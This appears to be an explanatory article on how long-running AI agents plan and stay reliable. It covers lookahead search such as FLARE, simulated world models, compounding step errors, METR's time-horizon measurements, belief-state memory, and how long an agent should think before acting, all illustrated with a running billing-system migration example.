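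An agent that commits to a whole plan carries an early misjudgement through to the end. Committing to one action at a time limits the damage from bad scores, because the agent can replan once it sees the real result. But replanning cannot restore a deleted database table, so the agent still needs to choose its first action well.

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of commitment in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Tree search that committed to a whole plan completed 73.5% of tasks, and FLARE completed 77.8%. The test used only 200 tasks, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

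### What FLARE gains and what it costs

On the knowledge graphs, FLARE was 11 to 12 percentage points more accurate than greedy choice in each collection, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. On CWQ, average accuracy was 59.8% with greedy choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE. LLaMA 8B with FLARE outperformed the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 points of it in the sixth.

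However, the smaller model used far more computation per decision. With 16 simulations, FLARE can make up to 16 model calls to propose actions and, if each score takes one call, another 16 to score the possible futures. Choosing one action can therefore take up to 32 calls, compared with about one for greedy choice, and a run of 500 actions could take up to 16,000. In practice, reusing scores reduces the number of calls.

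Much of FLARE's design is meant to reduce token use. With LLaMA 8B, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average across the three collections. Without the limit of eight proposals, it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. When it didn't reuse earlier scores, accuracy stayed almost the same but token use rose to 34,000.

FLARE also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CWQ, by 15.4 points in one framework and 10.2 in the other, more than the 11.2 and 8.1 points that LLaMA 8B gained. But none of the four models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

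### Scores that already include the future

Training on outcomes could undermine the central claim that step-by-step choice is short-sighted. If an action's score equals its long-run value, then greedy choice, which takes the highest-scoring action at each step, is optimal. The first proposition then does not apply, because such a score would never rank the worthless action higher.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives a version of this point for models that write one token at a time. Suppose the aim is to favour texts with a high final reward $r$ while staying close to what an original model $\pi_0$ would write. The best rule for choosing the next token is then

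$$\pi^{*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_t$ is the next token and $\tau$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The last factor is an average over every way the original model might finish the text. A model that had learned this factor could choose one token at a time and still take full account of the ending. The hard part is learning it accurately, especially for jobs unlike those in training.

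Some trained networks appear to represent future moves internally. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises two examples. In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, researchers detected the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. In a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they found a representation of the sequence of pushes that would solve it. These findings show that training can produce internal lookahead, but each network plays only one game, so the findings don't show how much lookahead a general agent has.

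Wang, Wu and colleagues' ALFWorld results partly support this objection. A policy that reasoned before acting and was trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 77.4% of tasks. FLARE's success rate was only 0.4 percentage points higher, a difference of about one task in 250. The researchers describe such training as planning done in advance. They argue that the resulting agent lacks an explicit way to revise early decisions during a run, but that limitation made almost no difference to success on these household tasks.

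### Do reasoning models use the futures they write out?

Reasoning models often write about several possible futures before they act, so they appear to look ahead without a separate search program. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects what the models choose. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was visible, they converted 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered.

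On average, the models' deepest line of play reached 1.8 turns ahead. Earlier research estimated four to six turns for people, though it inferred this from their moves. The researchers then compared several rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. For every model they analysed, a rule that judged only the position right after each candidate move predicted better than one that passed values back from the deepest positions. When they fitted a discount factor for how much deeper positions counted, it was near zero.

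They also removed parts of the reasoning from three models and had them choose again. Without any discussion of the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference, so the models chose mostly by the nearest positions even though they also wrote about distant ones.

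More reasoning still helped one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which considered more moves and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Across models, those that considered more candidate moves won more often, and depth added no measurable benefit once the researchers accounted for the number of moves. A longer list helps when a good move is easy to recognise but missing from the shorter list, so this finding is consistent with the proof about beam search. FLARE also depends on the list, since it can choose only actions that the model proposes.

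Ignoring deep positions may be sensible if a model predicts them badly, as the earlier results on planning with an inaccurate model suggest. The study covers only one board game, and its analysis of reasoning excludes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The study is therefore weak evidence about how today's leading agents plan a software project.

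*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six language models on a task closer to an agent's work, writing plans for a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action. It checked the plans for latent failures, which do not stop a plan from running but cause trouble later. Even the best model produced error-free plans at most 17% of the time. Explicitly simulating the consequences cut latent failures by up to 72% and irreversible ones by up to 75%. These are the largest reductions rather than typical ones, but they suggest that ordinary planning missed consequences that simulation could reveal.

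### Lookahead through a predicted world

In FLARE's knowledge-graph tests, the agent had the correct transition function, the rule that gives the next situation after each action. In real tasks, an agent usually has to predict the next situation with a world model, which can be a specially trained network, a program or a language model asked what would happen.

Even an imperfect world model can improve an agent's choices when it predicts only a short way ahead. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent proposed actions, a world model predicted the page that would follow each one, and the agent picked the most promising action. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 14.5% to 25.5%. The method needed seven model calls per step.

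An agent's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it looks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the result of each possible action on a website. WebDreamer's developers reported that it performed worse as they simulated more steps. If each predicted step has an independent 5% chance of error, a simulation is fully correct 86% of the time after three steps but only 36% after 20.

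An agent with a bad enough simulator can do worse than an agent with none. In the billing tree, a simulator that missed every later effect would leave the scores at +3, +2 and 0, so the agent would delete the records just as a greedy agent does, but use more computation. A simulator that wrongly predicted a disaster could also make the agent reject a good action that a greedy agent would have taken.

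*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) found that, in artificial worlds with known rules, planning worked better with a simulator written as code than with one that made up its predictions. The language models were small enough to run locally, so larger ones may predict better.

A simulator written as code does not accumulate prediction errors if the code is correct. In the same work, a language model turned written rules into programs, and software checked them before use. The programs exactly reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps, while direct prediction by a language model reproduced none in full. This method works only where someone can state the rules, as with tax calculations in the billing move. The checks can also miss errors. When a weaker model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none followed the rules in every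 case.

*Seer* (2026) adds lookahead to research agents without retraining them. It simplifies the prediction problem in another way, by using a simulator that predicts only what a tool will return for a given call. A separate evaluator then helps the agent choose between calls.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact simulator, which was a copy of the environment where they could try actions first. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes and controlling a robot arm. The billing agent could do something similar by running the deletion on a copy of the database and producing test invoices from that copy.

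Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, one did the same and two did slightly better. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 41% to 43%. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks, and its largest gain was on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and fell from 35% to 27%. Telling models to simulate before every action lowered average performance on all four tasks.

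Many failed runs contained repeated actions or constant replanning with little progress. Runs with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, though this may be partly because models called the simulator more when a task was already going badly. Current agents may use a simulator better, since GPT-5 has had several successors and the test didn't include Claude or Gemini models.

These results seem to conflict with FLARE's, possibly because the two systems use simulated results differently. In FLARE, a program averages the scores and picks the action with the highest average, so a badly rated future always lowers the value of the action that led to it. In the test by Qian and colleagues, the simulated result was added to the prompt as text, and the model had to work out what it meant for the next action. That might well be hard for models that write out distant moves without using them,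 as in four-in-a-row. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two methods with the same model and task.

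## What goes wrong as a run gets longer?

An agent that avoids a bad first choice can still fail at any of the hundreds of steps that follow. Suppose that a run needs $n$ steps, that each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the result. The run then succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability $p$ = 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. With $p$ = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps in the first case and after 693 in the second. An improvement that is hard to notice on a single step can therefore make it feasible to run an agent for ten times as many steps.

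Few real errors are final, because an agent can often notice and repair them. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step, $d$ the share of errors that the agent notices in time, and $r$ the share of those that it repairs. The chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - dr)\bigr)^n.$$

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps ($e$ = 0.01), notices 80% of its errors ($d$ = 0.8) and repairs 90% of those it notices ($r$ = 0.9), it succeeds on 76% of 100-step runs, compared with 37% if it repaired none. At 500 steps, it succeeds on 25% of runs, compared with 0.7% without repair. Noticing every error doesn't raise the success rate if the agent can't repair any of them.

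The timing of a check matters a lot, since the billing agent can repair its deletion far more easily on Monday than on Wednesday. Checks can also do damage. If needless repairs spoil correct work at one step in 400, success over 100 steps drops from 76% to 59%. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. The billing agent can get such evidence by comparing last month's invoices from both systems, but not by rereading its own conversion plan.

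### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon shows how success falls with length in practice, with length measured in skilled-human time. METR (2026) has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times, and then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

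A model may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks out of 228 that take a person eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of those. None took longer than 30 hours.

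*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand and without a margin of error.

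Small changes in the analysis moved the earlier estimates a great deal. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

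ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon estimate. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

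Most of METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and a result that software can check. The November update included work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI are far shorter than METR's trend implies. He compares different kinds of task, so his evidence bears more on how far METR's results apply to other work than on whether METR measured them correctly.

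### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The minutes are those a person would need, whatever time the agent takes. With $T_{50}$ for the 50% horizon,

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

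If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. This model roughly fits METR's data. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

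If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 5 hours 9 minutes or more. Its measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at most 0.19.

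The mismatch is only weak evidence against a constant rate. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, and the 50% horizon is in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. For models released before Mythos Preview, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of these maximum changes applied to Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon would be 10.4 hours and its 80% horizon 6.2 hours, a ratio of 0.6, which is well above Ord's prediction.

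The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon also depends on failures that have little to do with long runs. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, which flattened its whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. The ratio rose from roughly 0.1 to more than 0.2, although the results on longer tasks had not changed.

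A reanalysis of many models gives better evidence than a single ratio. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the overall failure rate, and $k$ sets how that rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if $k$ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. This result led Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With $k$ at about 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's ratio of 0.19 would correspond to a $k$ of about 0.7.

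Newer models have a lower $\lambda$, but $k$ has changed little. Progress has therefore come from failing less often at every task length, and the agents' curve still differs in shape from the human one. METR scores only the final result of each attempt and doesn't record when during a run an agent went wrong, so a failure rate that falls "as a task goes on" is inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones. The data therefore can't establish whether the curves differ because people correct their errors better, as Hamilton suggests.

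A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 2 hours on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 6 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The long tasks it can still solve are mostly of the easy kind, so the average failure rate falls even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a run. This explanation is plausible because GPT-5 always solves some tasks and always fails others of similar length. Ord raised the same possibility for the human curve, which combines people of different ability.

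Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks also fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 46% success on tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 21%. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring would have given 5%. However, OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over and may have been more selective about the long ones.

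The choice of curve matters most for work that must almost never fail. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for seven others. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the length METR's curve gives, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right. A company that needs its invoices right 99 times in 100 can learn little from a 50% horizon.

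### Errors that make further errors likelier

All these curves describe tasks as a whole. Within a run, an error can also raise the chance of another. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of steps until its first error and at 3% of steps afterwards. Over 500 steps, it makes 13 errors on average, compared with 5 if the rate stayed at 1%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up the words it received and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

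Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, even where smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To test whether the length of the text was the cause, the researchers put wrong answers in the history. Models made more new errors when their own earlier turns contained more errors, and greater size alone did not remove the effect.

Reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect of seeing earlier errors. Since the leading agents now reason before answering, the result applies mainly to an earlier generation of models. Keeping a running total is also much simpler than a software project, where later work depends on earlier work, so a mistake can mislead an agent even if seeing errors has no effect in itself. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth of time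 horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

### What an agent acts on when its history no longer fits

How a harness compacts a long history determines which errors the agent still sees and which facts it loses. Four substitutes for the full history are common, and harnesses often combine them.

| What the agent sees | In the billing move | How it can mislead |
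|---|---|---|
| Summary of earlier work | "Customer table imported after removing duplicates" | Leaves out that some duplicates had two subscriptions |
| Notes the agent wrote | "Tax rounding: old system rounds each line" | Contains only what seemed important at the time |
| Passages retrieved from a stored log | The original import error, fetched on request | The agent may not know what to search for |
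| Explicit belief state | "Table complete: uncertain. Still to check: removed rows" | A wrong belief can guide every later step |

A belief state comes from the theory of decisions under partial information. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the belief that the world is in state $s$ is

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

An exact belief of this kind contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so an agent could discard the rest. A language model can only approximate it, usually with a list of statements about the current situation. A belief state differs from a summary of past events because it records what is probably true now and what remains unknown.

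*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called PoS (Progression of States), built around such a list. It keeps a record of relevant objects, their conditions and the relations between them, with the source of each entry and the model's confidence in it. It also lists what the agent still has to find out or change, and the agent works on one of these items at a time.

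After each action, the agent proposes an update to the list. A second component, which uses the same model, looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims the evidence does not support. The agent revises the update before relying on it.

PoS also detects when a run has stalled. Over a recent stretch of steps, it measures the share of open items that have remained open ($P$), the share of steps without progress ($S$) and how often the same situation has come back ($R$). It combines them into a health score,

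$$H = 1 - P \times \max(S, R),$$

which it calculates separately for things to learn and things to do, keeping the lower result. In a run like the one in which an agent waited 81 turns for "Alex Turner", the open question would stay open and no step would bring progress, so $P$ and $S$ would be 1 and the score 0.

PoS's remedy depends on how the run has stalled. If nothing changes, PoS rules out the action that had no effect. If the agent is repeating a cycle of actions, PoS blocks one of them. If the agent has drifted to other matters, PoS directs it back to the open item. On all four benchmarks, these specific instructions worked better than a general prompt to recover.

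The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks), LOCA-Bench (longer execution tasks), RCA-100 (diagnosing software failures) and ClinDiag (medical diagnosis). The table gives success rates with the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

| What the agent acted on | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Compressed history (ACON) | 66.4% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 39.7% |
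| Audited task records (LongHorizon-Harness) | 72.4% | 52.6% | 26.2% | 40.6% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without the consistency check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |

PoS also came first on every benchmark with the other two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, though sometimes narrowly. With GLM-5.3, it completed 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 93.3% with the full history.

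On the execution tasks, much of PoS's benefit came from checking the beliefs. Without the consistency check, PoS did little better on LOCA-Bench than an agent with the full history, and worse than one with a compressed history. When beliefs go unchecked, the agent can keep treating an early mistake as fact. Removing the check made almost no difference in medical diagnosis, where the patient's underlying condition stays the same during the run.

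On RCA-100, PoS solved 40 of 103 cases, compared with 25 using the full history, but it used about five times as many tokens per case (1.8 million instead of 356,000). The agent choosing the actions used a fifth fewer tokens than before, and the rest went into maintaining and checking the beliefs. The comparison therefore combines the effect of an explicit belief state with that of extra computation, which might also have helped if the agent had used it for something else.

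Shortening the history can also lower scores. PACE, which keeps more or less detail depending on what it predicts the next action will need, scored 24 to 28 points lower on LOCA-Bench than keeping the full history. Compression became more useful when Luo and colleagues lengthened the benchmark's descriptions from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. PoS's score stayed roughly level from 96,000 tokens onwards, and at 256,000 it was 11 to 16 points above the best alternative.

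### Information that goes stale during a wait

An agent's belief can become false before the agent uses it. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, Prakash (2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, may wait two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for delivery. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer.

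Harnesses for such work often use durable execution, which records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. This prevents a restart from losing two days of work, but the restored quote dates from before the wait and may be out of date. Prakash therefore distinguishes durability from correctness.

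The more facts a plan depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is out of date, much as errors compound across steps. If a price has a 5% chance of changing each day, it has a 90% chance of still being valid after two days and a 34% chance after three weeks. If a plan depends on ten such prices that change independently, the chance that all ten still hold after two days is 36%.

Agents may not notice that time has passed, because a tool result looks the same in the prompt after two minutes as after two days. *Your LLM Agents Are Temporally Blind* (2025) introduced TicToc, a test made up of conversations that each end with a question. Whether the agent should call a tool again before answering depends on how much time has passed. Without timestamps, most models' choices matched people's preferences only slightly more often than chance would. Adding timestamps helped a little, but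 the best agreement was only about 65%. Newer models may do better.

A harness can supply the time of each observation, but the agent still has to decide which facts to read again. The reasoning is the same as for the Monday evening check. If rereading a fact takes one minute and acting on an outdated value would waste five hours, a one in 300 chance that the fact has changed is enough to justify rereading it. So the billing agent should compare the customer tables on both servers again on Wednesday, just before it switches billing over, even though they matched on Monday.

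## How long should an agent think before it acts?

When the billing agent compares the customer tables again on Wednesday, it uses a few minutes that it could have spent on other work. Reasoning about what to do next also takes time from other work. In the theory of rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, thinking is itself an action, and its value comes only from the action that follows it. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) sums up the rule that an agent keeps thinking while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the value of the time it uses.

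### The value of computation

Suppose the best action an agent has found so far is worth 10. If it thinks for five more minutes, it has a 30% chance of finding an action worth 14 and will otherwise find nothing better. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If each minute of thought reduces the payoff by 0.2, five minutes reduce it by 1 and the agent should keep thinking. If each minute reduces it by 0.3, five minutes reduce it by 1.5 and the agent should act. The break-even loss is 0.24 a minute.

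The value of computation puts this in general terms. With $Q(a)$ for the agent's present estimate of what action $a$ is worth, and $Q_c(a)$ for its estimate after a computation $c$,

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a Q_c(a)\Bigr] - \max_a Q(a) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Thinking is useful only if it could change the agent's choice. If the agent will copy the old database whatever it concludes, ten minutes of reasoning about the copy is wasted time.

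A minute of thinking mainly takes up time the agent could have used for something else. This matters little on Monday morning, when there is slack before the deadline, but on Wednesday afternoon a minute of thought may delay the move itself.

### Why agents have to estimate this value

Calculating exactly how long to think would take an agent more time than it saved. To find the value of five minutes of thought, the agent would need the probability of every conclusion it might reach and the value of the action each would lead to. Working these out is close to doing the thinking. The agent would also have to consider sequences of thoughts, and with ten possible lines of thought at each step and time for five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, each with several possible results. The calculation also takes time, so the agent would first have to decide whether to do it.

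One shortcut is to estimate the value of only the next step of thinking, but this can make an agent stop too early. Suppose comparing invoices takes ten minutes, each minute reduces the total value by 0.2, and the comparison gives no result halfway through. The first five minutes alone have a value of −1, so an agent that looks only five minutes ahead never starts. Yet the whole comparison is worthwhile if it has a 60% chance of revealing the action worth 14, which is 4 more than the current choice, because its value is then 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4.

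Another approach is to use an anytime algorithm, which can return a useful answer whenever the agent stops it and usually a better one the longer it runs. The agent then doesn't have to fix its thinking time in advance. Suppose the expected value of the answer, before subtracting anything for delay, is 10 at the start, 11.2 after five minutes, 11.8 after ten and 12 after fifteen. If each minute of delay subtracts 0.2, the agent should stop after five minutes, because the next five would add 0.6 and subtract 1. If each minute subtracts 0.1, it should stop after ten. A search over simulated futures can work this way, because at any point it has an average score for each action it has tried.

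Reasoning models usually write their reasoning before their action, so interrupting them partway can leave the agent with no action. A harness can cut the reasoning short and force the model to choose an action, but the model may not have found a good one yet.

### When the best answers arrive too late

Barazandeh and colleagues studied hard deadlines in a simulated automated laboratory, where an agent supervises the production of optical fibre or quantum dots (semiconductor nanoparticles). After one, three or five noisy measurements, the agent accepts or rejects a sample. In one study, it could also measure again or adjust the process. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, with a tiny penalty subtracted in each case for removing the sample. If the agent gives no valid answer by the deadline, the system rejects the sample by default. The process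 has only 42 hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the best decision exactly.

An answer can add value only if it differs from the fallback and arrives on time. One way to estimate the value a model adds is to multiply the share of its answers that arrive on time by the average gain over the fallback across all its answers. This is correct only if late and on-time answers have the same average gain.

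Let $q$ be the share of answers that are valid. Among these, let $T$ be 1 for an answer that arrives on time and 0 for a late one, and let $v$ be its gain over the fallback. The multiplication then overestimates the gain by

$$-q\,\text{Cov}(T, v) = q\,p\,(1-p)\,(g_{\text{late}} - g_{\text{punctual}}),$$

where $p$ is the punctual share of the valid answers, and $g_{\text{late}}$ and $g_{\text{punctual}}$ are the average gains of the two groups. The covariance, Cov, is negative when late answers tend to be the more valuable ones.

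Suppose all answers are valid, half arrive on time and the average gain is 0.2. The predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most, the answers that arrive on time might gain 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.35 if they had arrived on time. The system then receives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The formula gives the difference, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

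The main studies compared direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, with its answers after low-effort thinking. With no deadline, thinking cut the average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Much of this reduction came from the model detecting that no time was left for further measurements. Higher effort brought no detectable further improvement but made the slowest answers slower.

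A short deadline removed almost all of the advantage of thinking before answering. In 600 accept-or-reject decisions, thinking earned 0.123 more per decision than answering directly when the deadline was 60 seconds, but only 0.005 more when it was 2.1 seconds. About half of the thinking answers met the shorter deadline. In another 600 decisions, the clock started when the measurement became available, before the software had prepared the request. Preparation and the pauses between requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and thinking had no advantage with a 2.1-second deadline.

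To find out whether the deadline discarded better answers or made the model give worse ones, the researchers recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions with 60 seconds allowed, then checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. When the model was allowed to think, 45% of its answers would have met the deadline. These gained 0.05 on average, while the late ones gained 0.25. The model could choose to answer without thinking, and it did so in 96% of the on-time answers.

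Averaged over groups of similar decisions, the multiplication predicted that thinking would gain 0.047. The actual gain was 0.023, less than half the gain from direct answers. A repeat with 300 new decisions found a similar overestimate, but this time thinking did slightly better than direct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for the overestimate is therefore stronger than the evidence for which mode is better.

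The result also depends on the fallback. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the sample were accepted whenever an answer was late. Under this unsafe fallback, late answers were far more harmful, and the multiplication underestimated the advantage of thinking at some deadlines. For the billing agent, long thought on Wednesday afternoon is much less risky if a missed deadline leaves the old server running than if it triggers the switch automatically.

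Stronger models faced the same problem on harder decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the best action in 88% of the hard cases, but its median answer time was 7.8 seconds, up from 2.8 seconds on easy cases. Of the six configurations tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering directly delivered the most value at 2.1 seconds, and Opus with faster, more expensive output delivered the most from 4 seconds onwards.

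Sharing a server can also delay answers that a model thinks through first. With Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the share of these answers that met a 45-second deadline from 79.2% to 1.4%, although the server's total output tripled. An agent that delegates work to dozens of copies of itself could slow them all this way.

One possible remedy is to request a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the direct one only if the thinking one is late. In a replay of recorded answers, this earned slightly more than using whichever mode was better alone at each deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

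The covariance formula holds for deadlines of any length, but the measured effects come from single, synthetic decisions with deadlines of at most a minute. With Sonnet 5.5, whose direct answers were already good, the researchers detected no benefit from thinking and no effect of the deadline. They also could not separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty, since hard cases take longer and leave more to gain. When they used each of the two estimates to choose between configurations, the resulting net values differed in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value.

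### Worlds that move while the agent thinks

Most tests of agents pause the world while the model thinks. In Vending-Bench, for example, which simulates running a small business, time advances only when the agent acts (*ARE*, 2025). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

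GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest overall on *Gaia2*, at 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks. Barazandeh and colleagues note that models did worse on these tasks at higher reasoning effort. These scores predate today's leading models.

A harness can run fast and slow thinking at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games, including Snake, that continue while the model thinks. Its AgileThinker system combines quick reactions with extended planning. As the games became harder and faster, it outperformed agents that used only one of the two.

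Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, object that such systems fix the ratio of thinking to acting in advance. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose this ratio itself while playing Snake and Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road. Each game advanced whenever the model had written a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move.

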